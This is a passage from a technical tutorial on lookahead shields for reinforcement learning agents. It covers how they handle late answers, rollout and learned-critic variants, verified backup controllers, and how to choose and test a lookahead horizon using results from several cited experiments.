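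Even if a search is unfinished, one path that survives seven steps is enough for the action to pass the check for H = 7. When outcomes depend on chance, the shield may also be able to allow an action before the search finishes. Suppose it has examined outcomes that make up 97 percent of the total probability for a plan, with accidents making up 1 percentage point. The risk is then at most 4 percent, even if every remaining outcome is an accident. The shield can allow the action if the threshold is 5 percent, but it cannot yet decide if the threshold is 2 percent.

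The system then has to act without a verdict. The easiest option is to carry out the agent's choice, but this removes the protection just when it may matter most. It's especially risky if the agent trained with a shield and never learned to avoid the dangers itself. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with a reckless version of their Snake agent. When tested without a shield, it won 870 of 1,000 games if it had also trained without one, and 698 if it had trained with a shield that only blocked risky actions. Penalising the agent for each blocked action during training raised the latter figure to 776 at best. With the shield on during testing, all versions won between 906 and 925 games. These results suggest that agents can come to depend on the shield, but they don't measure the effect of a single late answer, because the unshielded tests left the shield out for whole games.

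The second option is to wait until the search finishes. This works for the cart on the open grid, but not for the cart in the lane or for a car with faster traffic behind it. If other agents keep moving during the wait, the result may also be out of date when the search ends. The shield therefore has to check waiting beforehand, as it would any other action, and account for the opponents' moves in the meantime.

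In the racing-car experiments, a cautious fallback sometimes coincided with more collisions. The backup controller drives at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stops if an obstacle is less than half a metre away. It reduced or prevented collisions in most of the simulated settings where cars had collided. But in one setting with two opponents, a car that had completed all five runs without a collision collided in every run once the safety check and the backup controller were active. The opponents drove at 0.5 metres per second, so they may have run into the slower car. Musau and colleagues don't discuss this case, and there were no collisions with three opponents at the same speed, so the cause remains unclear.

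The third option is to keep a safe manoeuvre ready. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes systems that can return at any time to the last safe trajectory they computed. A lookahead shield finds such a trajectory with every successful check. If the next check is late, the system can follow that trajectory for another step. With H = 9, the cart has eight actions left after carrying out the first, so the shield has up to 800 milliseconds to find a new trajectory.

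But a path that is safe for nine steps may end in a dead end, and following it only postpones the accident. The stored manoeuvre should therefore end in a state where the system can stay safe. For the cart, that could be any cell on the open grid.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) bases its whole design on this. At each decision, the main controller proposes a command, and a backup controller adds further commands that should bring the system to safety. These might steer a car to the side of the road and stop it, or take a drone to the nearest emergency landing site. A separate program checks the complete sequence. If it passes, the system can carry out the first command and keep the rest as its new backup plan. Otherwise, the old plan still applies.

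The program also follows the old plan if the check doesn't finish in time. Jäger and colleagues describe such designs as returning to a stored safe sequence when time runs out. A new command takes effect only after its check has succeeded, so the result of an unfinished check is never needed.

This protection depends on the accuracy of the predictions behind the stored plan. If another car has stopped at the side of the road since the last successful check, pulling over there is no longer safe. Such changes become more likely the longer the system relies on an old plan, so the prediction has to allow for what others might do until the manoeuvre is complete. The racing car's check assumes that opponents keep their speed and direction, which is more plausible over one second than over ten.

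Frequent late answers also reduce performance. When one answer is late, the car follows the stored plan for one control period, after which the main controller can take over again. If answers keep coming late, the car pulls over and stops. An engineer can then shorten the horizon, as long as it still covers the deepest dead end, or lower the car's speed, which shortens the stopping distance and therefore the horizon the car needs.

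## Looking further with rollouts and learned risk estimates

A shield that can't finish its search in time can keep the same horizon by following far fewer paths or by using a learned estimate of which states tend to end badly. Both methods make long horizons practical to compute, but the shield then no longer searches for every possible way out.

### Simulating only the agent's own choices

A rollout is a simulated run in which the agent's own policy chooses every action. To judge a proposed action, the shield runs m rollouts of H steps that begin with that action and counts how many stay safe. This takes m · H simulated steps, so doubling the horizon doubles that number, whereas in a full tree it squares the number of paths.

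If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, all rollouts are identical and one is enough. The Atari shield of Giacobbe and colleagues begins with this check. Otherwise, the share of safe rollouts estimates the probability p that the agent stays safe, and the shield needs enough rollouts to make the estimate reliable.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, gives the number. It limits the probability that the estimate is wrong by ε or more:

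Pr(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where log is the natural logarithm. For an estimate within 5 percentage points with 99 percent confidence, ε is 0.05, δ is 0.01, and the shield needs 1,060 rollouts. The cart with slipping wheels could search a full tree only three steps deep in its 100 milliseconds. It can simulate 1,060 rollouts of nine steps in 95 milliseconds.

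That figure leaves out the agent's network, which has to choose the action at 8,480 of the 9,540 steps, all but the first of each rollout. At a millisecond per choice, this would take about 8.5 seconds. But the network can process all the rollouts as one batch per step, which graphics processors do well.

In this formula, m does not depend on the horizon or the number of states. Halving ε quadruples m, and an estimate within 0.1 percentage points would take 2.6 million rollouts. But the inequality is loose when accidents are rare. If 1,060 rollouts contain no accident, the shield can rule out a risk above 0.43 percent with 99 percent confidence.

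The confidence also applies to each decision separately. At ten decisions per second, a 1 percent chance of a bad estimate allows an average of one bad estimate every ten seconds.

### What a rollout can't show

Rollouts measure the risk of the agent's own policy. The bounded-safety rule is based on whether any continuation is safe or, when outcomes depend on chance, on the lowest risk any policy could achieve. The agent's policy can't have a lower risk than that, so with an accurate simulator and enough rollouts, a rollout shield won't allow an action that the rule would block at the same horizon and threshold.

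A rollout shield will block many actions that the rule would allow. Suppose the cart is on the open grid and its agent, if left alone, would drive it into the wall on the sixth move. A rollout shield with H = 9 blocks the first move, although the cart could stop at any time. A shield that searches for a safe continuation would let the cart drive and intervene at the sixth move.

Rollouts can also reveal a dead end at a shorter horizon than a full search. If the agent never brakes in the lane and would crash on the fifth action, counting the entry, rollouts with H = 5 are enough to block the entry. A full search needs H = 9 because it also considers the best possible braking. This advantage is unreliable because it disappears once the agent learns to brake.

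When the shield blocks an action, rollouts of that action don't show what to do instead. The shield has to run new rollouts for each alternative or hand control to a backup policy, which may be no safer than the blocked action.

### From latent shielding to approximate model-based shielding

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) describes latent shielding, which uses rollouts in a learned model. As the agent gains experience, a neural network learns to compress each observation into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and to predict the next latent state. Another network labels latent states safe or unsafe. The shield simulates rollouts in this model, with a little noise added to the agent's choices, and blocks the agent's proposed action if too many rollouts are unsafe. It then tries other actions, and picks one at random if none passes.

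The shield was tested on two tasks. In a grid world, the agent sees an image of the grid and has to avoid red cells. In the other task, a car must drive quickly to the edge of a cliff without going over, while its controls sometimes stick. The shield looked 2 steps ahead in the grid world and 6 on the cliff road, with 20 rollouts or fewer per check. A later paper gives the shield's lookahead as 15 steps, but that was the length of the simulated runs used to train the agent. With 20 rollouts, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the estimate is within 36 percentage points of the true value, at 99 percent confidence.

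The table shows averages over five trained agents. The last column is for the exact Atari shield, which had access to the real simulator.

| Task | Violations | No shield | Latent shield | Exact shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Whole training | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Fixed grid | Per test episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| New grid each time | Whole training | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| New grid each time | Per test episode | 33.7 | 4.5 | 0 |
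| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | Whole training | 90 | 58 | 24 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | Whole training | 158 | 92 | 80 |

In the grid world, the agent can always stand still, so there are no dead ends and one step of lookahead would be enough. The exact shield prevented every violation there. The violations that remained under the latent shield must therefore come from its learned model and small samples, and a longer horizon would not have removed them.

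A learned shield also needs examples of accidents before it can predict them. He et al. kept their shield off for the first 10 episodes in the grid world and the first 60 on the cliff road, because an untrained model may label everything unsafe and stop the agent from exploring.

Goodall and Belardinelli developed this into approximate model-based shielding. Their shield uses 512 rollouts of 15 steps each, or 7,680 model steps per decision. A full tree of that depth for an Atari game with 18 actions would have about 7 × 10^18 paths. A safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of later harm from a state, extends the lookahead from 15 to 30 steps. If the shield blocks an action, a second policy trained only to avoid violations takes over, but the shield doesn't check that policy's actions.

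The shield allows an action only if at least 99 percent of the 512 rollouts are safe, so at most 5 may be unsafe. This threshold is stricter than the target, a risk of at most 10 percent, to leave a margin of 9 percentage points for error. An action with a true risk of 5 percent almost never passes, and one with a risk of 1 percent passes only about 60 percent of the time.

Goodall and Belardinelli first tried the method on two Atari games, where 30 steps equal two seconds of play. Over 40 million frames of training, violations fell from 11,726 to 8,579 in Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest. The best score rose in Assault but dropped from 11,400 to 7,040 in Seaquest.

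They then moved to a newer learned model and five games. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) added three tasks from Safety Gym, in which simulated robots drive around hazards to reach a goal. In these tasks, the agent kept heading into a hazard and the shield kept braking, so the researchers also penalised the agent for violations during training. The comparison agent in Safety Gym also had a penalty, but no shield.

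| Task | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |
| PointGoal1 | 24,996 | 9,354 | 63% |
| PointGoal2 | 52,157 | 29,720 | 43% |
| CarGoal1 | 28,639 | 11,423 | 60% |

The Safety Gym figures are averages over five runs. In those tests, the shielded agents learned more slowly and collected less reward, for example 10.6 instead of 15.8 in PointGoal2. The Atari figures come from one run per game, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. In Enduro, an unshielded agent of another type had 108,000 violations, fewer than the shielded agent.

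All of these experiments used the same settings of 15 and 30 steps, so they don't show how much the long lookahead contributed. DoubleDunk has the second-largest reduction, but its rule against stepping out of bounds is shallow, so a much shorter horizon might have worked nearly as well for that rule.

### How model errors grow with depth

The errors of a learned model grow with every simulated step, but at most linearly. Suppose that in every state, the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most α. Goodall and Belardinelli show that after t steps, its probabilities are off by at most t · α, because each step adds at most α to the existing error. If a run ends at its first accident, the same reasoning limits the error in the estimated risk over H steps to H · α.

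The error can come close to this limit. Suppose a robot has a 0.3 percent chance of a dangerous slip at each step, and the model leaves slips out. Over 30 steps, the true risk is 8.6 percent and the model's estimate is zero, so the error is 8.6 percentage points, just under the H · α limit of 9. A proof in the 2023 paper halves the limit to 4.5, but the error in this example is larger than that, so H · α is the figure to use.

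To keep the total error within ε, the shield can reserve half of it for sampling and half for the model. Halving the sampling error means four times as many rollouts:

m ≥ 2 · log(2/δ) / ε².

The Safety Gym experiments use ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.01. With these settings, a perfect model requires 328 rollouts and a learned model requires 1,309. The experiments use 512 rollouts, which is enough for a perfect model but gives 75 percent confidence instead of 99 percent for a learned one.

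The other half of the allowed error limits the model's error per step to α ≤ ε/(2H), which is 0.3 percent for 15 steps and 0.15 percent for 30. It is very hard to check whether a model that learns from images stays within this limit. Goodall and Belardinelli call their assumption about the model's accuracy quite strong, and suggest that it may need to hold only in states that matter for safety.

In environments with few states, a formula gives the number of times the agent must try each action in a state. This number is proportional to 1/α², so doubling the horizon quadruples it. With four possible next states, five actions, a horizon of 30 and 99 percent confidence, the formula gives about 59 million tries per action. This is a worst-case bound, so real models may need far fewer. But a longer horizon in a learned model still needs more data, even if the computing time hardly matters.

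### A safety critic at the end of the simulation

A critic lets the shield stop simulating before the errors grow too large. For the cart, a critic trained on the outcomes of drives into the lane could flag the lane's first cell after a single simulated step. Unlike a stored list of dead ends, it can also flag new lanes that resemble those in its training data.

In approximate model-based shielding, an accident at step t costs C · γ^(t−1), where C is a fixed penalty and γ is the discount factor. The critic estimates the average cost after the last simulated state if the agent keeps following its policy. The shield adds this estimate to the cost of the simulated steps, and the rollout passes if the total is below

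C · γ^(T−1),

where T is the longer horizon, here 30. An accident that is certain to happen by step 30 costs at least this much, so the rollout fails. Later accidents cost less.

This works if the future after the last simulated state is certain. Otherwise, the critic's average can hide a large risk. In Safety Gym, γ was 0.997 and C was 10, so a rollout passed if its total was below 9.17. Suppose every rollout ends in a state with a 50 percent chance of an accident a few steps later. The critic correctly values that state at about 5, every rollout passes, and the shield estimates the risk as zero. If the shield had simulated all 30 steps, half of the rollouts would have ended in an accident and it would have blocked the action. With this rule, the critic can extend the horizon only for near-certain accidents.

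Small errors in the critic also change the effective horizon greatly, because γ is close to 1 and accidents at steps 30 and 40 add almost the same amount to the total. If the critic's error raises the total by 5 percent of C, the rollout fails for any certain accident up to step 48. If the error lowers it by 5 percent, the rollout passes even when an accident is certain just after the 15 simulated steps, so the critic no longer extends the lookahead.

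To keep overestimates of risk from making the shield too cautious, Goodall and Belardinelli train two critics and use the lower estimate. They also treat the first accident as the end of the run, because otherwise two accidents in the distant future could together count as much as an early one. However, using the lower estimate makes the shield more likely to miss a danger when only one critic's estimate is high.

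The critic halves the simulation by shortening each rollout from 30 steps to 15, so 512 rollouts take 7,680 model steps instead of 15,360. But it has to keep learning, because it estimates the risk under the agent's current policy, which changes throughout training.

### Replacing the simulation with a critic

A shield can also work without rollouts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a four-legged robot would keep going for the next H steps. They tested it on a simulated Unitree Go2.

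The training data come from recorded runs. A state is labeled "unsafe" if the run ends in a failure, such as a fall, within the next H steps, and "safe" otherwise. An unsafe state's weight in training is multiplied by 0.95 for each step between it and the failure, because an early state may not have caused a late fall. The weight is 28 percent at 25 steps and 8 percent at 50.

Falls become rare as the robot improves, so the researchers store unsafe examples separately and draw 80 percent of each training batch from them. They also penalise the critic if its safety score falls too quickly between consecutive safe states. Five networks make separate predictions, and the shield uses the average of the more pessimistic ones.

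The shield doesn't simply accept or reject an action, which here is a list of continuous motor commands. It changes the action by the smallest amount that, by a linear approximation, keeps the predicted safety high enough:

new action = u + a · max(0, c − a·u) / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ).

Here u is the proposed action, a is the direction in which changing u raises predicted safety fastest, and c is the value that a·u has to reach. The last term, σ²/λ, weakens the correction when the five networks disagree. The horizon doesn't appear in the formula. A critic trained for a 50-step horizon is the same size as one trained for a single step, so it takes the same time per decision.

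Ju and colleagues compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps (0.02, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second). They trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with either noisy motor commands or pushes twice as strong as in training. For each combination, they varied how often the disturbance occurred and averaged the results over five training runs.

All four horizons did better than no shield. With H = 1, the robot failed more often under strong disturbances because the critic detected danger too late. H = 25 gave the best or nearly the best success rate over a wide range of conditions. With H = 50, the shield became too cautious, which reduced the reward and in some conditions also the success rate. The paper plots these results as curves without a table of values, so the differences are hard to state exactly. Its list of settings gives H = 5, which conflicts with the 25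 steps recommended in the text.

They attribute the poor results at 50 steps to the difficulty of learning. Whether the robot falls a second from now depends on pushes that haven't happened yet, so similar states get different labels, and the critic may overfit its training data.

The fixed safety threshold may also contribute, because it makes the shield stricter as the horizon grows. Suppose random pushes give even a well-balanced robot a 1 percent chance of falling per step. The label is "unsafe" 22 percent of the time for H = 25 and 39 percent for H = 50, although the robot's situation is the same. Drawing most training examples from failures raises the predicted risk further. The experiment varied only the horizon, so it can't separate these causes.

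They also compared their critic with SafeFall, a method for predicting falls in humanoid robots. On flat ground, their critic warned of failures 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for SafeFall. On uneven ground, the figures were 25 and 17. If the critic was trained with a 25-step horizon, an average of 30 means that some warnings came before the state would have been labeled unsafe in training. The critic misclassified 8 percent of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 18 percent on uneven ground, compared with 17 and 25 percent for SafeFall.

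Another test compared this critic with a version that first simulates one step in a physics model. Under strong pushes on uneven ground, the model no longer matched the robot's actual movements. In one recorded run, it predicted a sharp drop in safety that did not happen, and the shield made unnecessary corrections. The version with the simulated step did better when motor noise was frequent but worse under pushes, so even one step of lookahead can hurt if the model is wrong.

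### Ending the lookahead with a verified backup

A short lookahead can give a lasting guarantee if it ends with a backup controller that is known to be safe. Model predictive shielding allows an action only if, in simulation, the backup controller can then bring the system within N steps to a state where it can remain safe. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. The Black-Box Simplex Architecture works in much the same way.

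For the cart, the backup controller can wait. Waiting stops the cart at once on the open grid, but in the lane the cart keeps rolling, so the shield blocks entry to the lane without searching for the crash. N has to cover the time the backup controller needs to reach safety, but it doesn't have to cover the deepest dead end. Each check follows only one path, but the shield may block a safe action, such as driving into a lane with a side exit that the backup controller can't use.

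Backup controllers also tend to be bad at the task. A robot that stops in front of every obstacle is safe but may never reach its goal. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues therefore add a planner. When the shield blocks an action, the planner looks n steps ahead for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward while passing only through states from which the backup controller could still recover. If it finds none, the backup controller takes over as before.

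The planning depth n doesn't affect safety, because every state in the plan has to pass the recovery test. Depth does affect the recovery regret, the reward the system loses on average by choosing a recovery action instead of the best possible one. Banerjee and colleagues prove that this loss is bounded and shrinks exponentially as n grows. The planner adds up the rewards for n steps and then relies on the agent's learned estimate of later rewards. It weights that estimate by γ^n, so errors in the estimate matter less in a longer plan.

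Planning time also grows exponentially with n, but the researchers report that a fairly small depth is enough in practice. If time runs out, the system loses some reward but can still fall back on the backup controller. The method relies on an accurate simulator and assumes a deterministic environment.

On 13 test tasks, their shield intervened 76 percent less often than ordinary model predictive shielding, and the trained agents earned 29 percent more reward.

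## Comparing horizons by experiment and choosing one

An engineer can calculate how far ahead a shield has to look to catch a known dead end, but has to run the agent with several horizons to measure how often it meets dead ends and how much reward it loses with a longer horizon.

### Atari games with a horizon of 5

Giacobbe and colleagues first tested seven trained agents without a shield, checking each against 43 safety rules (the extended abstract counts 42 rules and six agents). For each agent and rule, they ran 30 games of up to five minutes, each from a different start. An agent satisfied a rule if it kept the rule in all 30 games, which happened in 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and rule. 24 of the rules were broken by every agent.

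The researchers then added the shield with H = 5 to two agents, without further training. One had learned with DQN, an early method for learning Atari games from the screen, and the other with IQN, a newer method whose agent had played the most safe games of any agent. With the shield, both agents satisfied every shallow rule. A horizon of 3 was enough for every rule the researchers considered simple. The shield also prevented violations of some harder rules that the agents had kept in most games but not all.

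But the DQN agent still had no safe games for 26 of the 43 rules, and the IQN agent had none for 21. A chart in the extended abstract shows the same pattern for all six agents. With the shield, the number of rules that every agent satisfied rose from 4 to 9, but the number that no agent satisfied fell only from 24 to 22.

Giacobbe and colleagues compared horizons by plotting the computation each one needed alongside the rules that the shield first satisfied at that horizon. This chart is useful for any shield because it lets a designer weigh the benefit of each extra step against the added computation. But the scripts in *bounded-prescience*, the code published with the paper, stop at a horizon of 5, so the experiment can't show how many more rules the shield would have satisfied at a horizon of 10.

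A rule that produces no safe games may not need a longer horizon. One violation makes a whole game count as unsafe, so the number of safe games can stay at zero even after a large improvement. Suppose a game contains 50 dangerous situations and the shield resolves 90 percent of them. Only 0.5 percent of games are then completely safe, and a test of 30 games will most likely find none. Counting the violations in each game would show the improvement.

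Other rules require the agent to achieve something. *bounded-prescience* lists a Boxing rule that is broken if the match ends before the agent has knocked out its opponent. A knockout takes 100 hits, so the agent reaches a dead end once too little time is left to land the remaining hits. A shield that looks five actions ahead detects this only in the last five actions of the match.

The Bowling rule about hitting a pin has the longest known horizon, but it did not need a shield. The conference poster lists it among the four minimal rules, which all six agents satisfied on their own. It therefore makes sense to check which rules the agent breaks before working out a horizon for each.

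The games and the agents were deterministic, so playing from each of the 30 starts covered everything that could happen in that setup. If all 30 games were safe, the agent could not break the rule within the time limit from any of those starts. This result doesn't apply to games with sticky actions or other starting positions. Even if the 30 games had been a random sample of such conditions, an agent that breaks the rule in 9.5 percent of games would have a 5 percent chance of playing all 30 safely.

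### Horizons from 6 to 200 steps

In August 2026, Brorholt and colleagues made a much wider comparison, testing ten horizons in five small environments with between 202 and 2,000 states. Their program is given the possible transitions but estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience. It uses the worst-case probabilities consistent with these estimates, and allows an action if the risk over the next h steps is at most 5 percent.

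For each horizon and environment, they trained 100 agents together with the shield. They then used a model checker to calculate each final policy's probability of an unsafe episode, and measured its reward over 1,000 episodes. The table shows the averages for eight of the ten horizons.

| Horizon | Gravity: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Aircraft: unsafe | Antlion: unsafe | Sinkholes: unsafe |
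|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.61 | 40.1% | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 12 | 33.3% | 23.16 | 40.1% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.16 | 40.1% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.36 | 40.1% | 8.3% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| 75 | 6.9% | 13.55 | 40.1% | 8.3% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.27 | 0.0% | 8.3% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| 125 | 2.7% | 5.21 | 0.0% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.24 | 0.0% | 8.3% | 3.1% | 3.6% |

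These figures measure how much danger a longer horizon covers, not the delay it causes. The program recomputes the shield between episodes, once every 1,000, so a horizon of 200 doesn't slow down any decision. A shield that searches while the agent waits might miss its deadline at a much shorter horizon.

In "gravity", the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. Later checkpoints are more dangerous, and the agent can end the episode early at an exit. Without a shield, it earned a reward of 30.35 and crashed in 99.2 percent of episodes. With longer horizons, it was steadily safer but earned steadily less, probably because it skipped more checkpoints. Part of this effect comes from the fixed threshold, which allows less risk per step as the horizon grows.

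In "crossroads", the agent chooses between two roads at the start and then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but is dangerous. With horizons up to 75, the results were the same as without a shield, with a reward of 9.57 and 40.1 percent unsafe episodes. With horizons of 100 or more, the agent took the safe road and received a reward of 5.12.

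A danger concentrated near the end of the road would fit this jump, because the agent can't turn back by the time the shield detects it. This is only a guess, since Brorholt and colleagues don't give the risk at each step. An even risk per step can't explain the jump. To reach 40.1 percent over 100 steps, the risk would have to be about 0.5 percent per step, which adds up to more than 5 percent after 11 steps, so a shield with a horizon of 12 would have blocked the road.

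Whatever the cause, the result shows the risk of stopping the experiments too early. Someone who tried only 6, 12, 25, 50 and 75 steps would have seen no change and might have concluded that the horizon didn't matter.

In "aircraft", where the agent has to avoid another plane, episodes end after 20 steps, so a horizon longer than that adds nothing. The risk stays above the 5 percent threshold even though the horizon covers the whole episode. Brorholt and colleagues report that in most decisions there, no action met the threshold, so the shield had to use its fallback.

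In the last two environments, looking further ahead had no clear safety benefit. In "antlion", where the agent has to get around a predator, the risk rose from 3.1 percent at 6 steps to 4.9 percent at 50, then fell back to 3.1 percent at 200. The reward was also highest at the shortest horizon, at 6.42 compared with 5.33 at 200 steps. In "sinkholes", the risk hardly changed, but the reward rose from 48.50 at 6 steps to 57.12 at 50 and then levelled off. The researchers don't explain these patterns. Each agent learned under its own shield, so changing the horizon can change the route it learns, and that route may be more or less dangerous.

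Other settings can matter more than the horizon. When Brorholt and colleagues gave the shield the true probabilities in "gravity", at the standard horizon of 100, the agent earned 19.86 with 4.5 percent unsafe episodes. With estimated probabilities, it earned 8.27 at nearly the same risk. The cautious estimates therefore cut the reward by more than half, and a longer horizon would only have increased the loss. Even updating the shield every 1,500 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the reward to 11.02 and lowered the risk slightly.

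### What a violation has to cost

In "gravity", lengthening the horizon from 100 to 200 steps lowers the reward by 7.03 per episode and the risk of a violation by 2.5 percentage points. Over 100 episodes, that is 703 units of reward for 2.5 fewer violations, or about 281 per violation avoided. The longer horizon is therefore better if avoiding a violation is worth more than 281 units of reward, which is about what the unshielded agent earns in nine episodes.

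In general, the break-even cost is

C = (reward at the shorter horizon − reward at the longer one) / (risk at the shorter horizon − risk at the longer one).

The calculation assumes that the reported reward doesn't already include a penalty for violations. Brorholt and colleagues confirm this for their training plots, and it presumably holds for the final results too.

Comparing only two horizons can be misleading. At a cost of 281, the horizons of 100 and 200 are equally good, but 125 is better than both. To find the best one, the engineer can subtract the cost of a violation times the risk from each reward, and pick the highest result. For "gravity", this gives:

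| Cost of one violation | Best horizon |
|---|---|
| Below 10.5 | No shield |
| 10.5 to 34 | 25 |
| 34 to 92 | 50 |
| 92 to 182 | 75 |
| 182 to 235 | 100 |
| 235 to 331 | 125 |
| Above 331 | 200 |

The horizons of 6 and 12 are never the best choice. They reduce the agent's reward by several units but still leave a third to a half of episodes unsafe. If violations are minor enough for that rate to be acceptable, the agent does better without a shield.

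The boundaries at the top of the table are more reliable than those at the bottom, which are rough because they depend on differences of one or two percentage points. If nobody can say how much reward avoiding a violation is worth, the engineer can still set a maximum risk and choose the horizon with the highest reward among those whose risk is below it. With a maximum of 5 percent, that horizon would be 100.

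### Short horizons and computing time

The break-even calculation leaves out computing time, which Jin and colleagues measured for their predictive shield. They trained an agent in a small gridworld and then changed the obstacles. A separate controller keeps this agent safe at any horizon, so a longer horizon only helps it find a good route. Their setting N = 0 checks the next action, so N = 0, 1 and 2 correspond to horizons of 1, 2 and 3.

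In one test, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. In the other, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third time step. The table gives the number of steps the agent took divided by the fewest steps possible.

| Horizon | Obstacles: route | Obstacles: time per step | Gate: route | Gate: time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never arrived | – | 1.073 | 0.86 s |
| 2 | 1.062 | 1.15 s | 1.058 | 0.94 s |
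| 3 | 1.046 | 1.76 s | 1.050 | 0.97 s |

With a horizon of 1, the agent ran in circles in front of the new obstacles. A horizon of 2 solved the problem. A horizon of 3 shortened the route by only another 1.5 percent but increased the time per step by 53 percent.

The true increase is larger, because much of the measured time isn't spent on lookahead. An agent that Jin and colleagues retrained for the new obstacles took 0.72 seconds per step without a shield. If we subtract that, the shield's own time rises from about 0.43 to 1.05 seconds, a factor of 2.4. A horizon of 2 looks like the better choice for this task. Part of the remaining detour doesn't depend on the horizon, since the agent sometimes picks a safe action at random to avoid getting stuck.

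### Testing horizons on a new task

The experiments suggest the following order of work:

1. Run the agent without a shield. Count the violations of each rule separately, and save the simulator's state before every action.
2. Replay the accidents to find how deep the dead ends were, and start with a horizon one step longer than the deepest.
3. Measure how long the shield takes at this horizon in difficult situations, including dead ends. If it is too slow, try merging states or a better search order before shortening the horizon.
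4. Test this horizon, one about half as long and one about twice as long, with the same agent and the same starts. If the longest is too slow for real time, test it in a simulator that can pause.
5. Replay every violation that remains, and change whatever caused it.

The half-length test shows whether a shield that needs less computing time is good enough. The double-length test can reveal dangers like the one in "crossroads", which shorter horizons miss completely. If outcomes depend on chance, the engineer should also adjust the risk threshold to the horizon.

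During these tests, the shield should log violations, blocked actions, decisions where no action passed its check, its longest response time and the reward. It should also log the horizon it actually completed at each decision. The table shows how to read the results.

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Violation after a dead end of depth H or more | Horizon too short | Set H to the depth plus one |
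| Violation after a shallower dead end | Late answer, wrong model or faulty shortcut | Fix this before changing H |
| No action passes | Agent already in a dead end, or threshold too strict | Search further from earlier states |
| More blocked actions but no fewer violations | False alarms, or dangers the agent would have avoided | Check a sample of the blocked actions |
| Slowest answer near the deadline | Search too large | Speed up the search or reduce H |
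| Less reward but no fewer violations | Shield too strict | Return to the shorter horizon, unless replays show deeper dead ends |

In a deterministic task with an accurate simulator, a decision where no action passes means that the agent is in a dead end and that an earlier check missed it, unless the run began there. The log will contain such a decision before every accident that a short horizon causes. When outcomes are random, such a decision is weaker evidence of a dead end, because the agent may survive, or the threshold may be too strict for any action to pass, as probably happened in "aircraft".

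It's better to count the situations in which the shield blocks an action than the blocked actions themselves, because an agent that keeps trying to drive into the same obstacle can produce hundreds of blocks in a single situation. To check whether a block was justified, the engineer can restore the state and run a longer search after the blocked action. If the search finds a way to stay safe indefinitely, the block was a false alarm. In a deterministic task, any false alarm points to an error in the model or the search.

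The engineer must also decide whether to retrain the agent for each horizon. Giacobbe and colleagues added their shield to agents that were already trained, so any change in safety came from the shield alone. Brorholt and colleagues trained new agents for every horizon, which is closer to how the system would be used if the shield is present during training. But results then vary between training runs, so one agent per horizon isn't enough. A sensible compromise is to narrow down the horizons with one trained agent, then train several new agents for each of the best two or three.

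Small differences in risk take many test runs to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a risk of 4.0 percent from one of 1.5 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, an engineer needs about 670 runs per horizon. Telling apart the risks in "gravity" at 6 and 12 steps, which are 47.1 and 33.3 percent, still takes nearly 200 runs per horizon. If a horizon produces no violations in 300 runs, the engineer can rule out a risk above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Using the same starts and random numbers for both horizons can reduce the number of runs needed, provided the shield doesn't change the sequence of random numbers.

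The engineer can stop lengthening the horizon when replays reveal no dead ends that it misses and doubling it prevents no further violations in tests. If the task has a fixed end, the horizon never has to be longer than the task. Otherwise, the deadline or the break-even point limits the horizon. If the deadline forces the engineer to stop while replays still show deeper dead ends, the shield isn't enough on its own, and the system needs a verified backup controller or a lower speed.

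### A horizon for the cart

Suppose that without a shield, the cart's agent crashes in 40 of 1,000 test runs, each time in the one-way lane. In the replays, every crash traces back to the move into the lane, a dead end of depth 8, so the first horizon to test is 9.

The engineer reserves half of the cart's 100 milliseconds per decision for the shield, as Musau and colleagues did for their racing car. Each simulated step takes 15 microseconds, including the time to restore a saved state. A search that merges equal states therefore takes up to 37 milliseconds at H = 9 and just over 50 at H = 10, so 9 is the longest horizon that fits in the shield's 50 milliseconds.

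With H = 5, the cart still crashes in all 40 runs, and the same would happen with H = 8. With H = 9, it never enters the lane. The engineer then tests H = 18 in a simulator that pauses during the search, which takes up to 292 milliseconds per decision. The shield blocks the same moves as with H = 9, so the test has found no dead end that H = 9 misses. How heavily a violation is penalized doesn't matter here, because the cart is deterministic and the shield blocks only moves that make a crash certain.

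The engineer therefore chooses H = 9. If someone later adds a lane in which the cart can last 12 actions, the engineer will need H = 13, and the same search would take up to 110 milliseconds. Listing each reachable cell once would reduce this to about 23 milliseconds plus the time for look-ups, so the cart could keep its speed.
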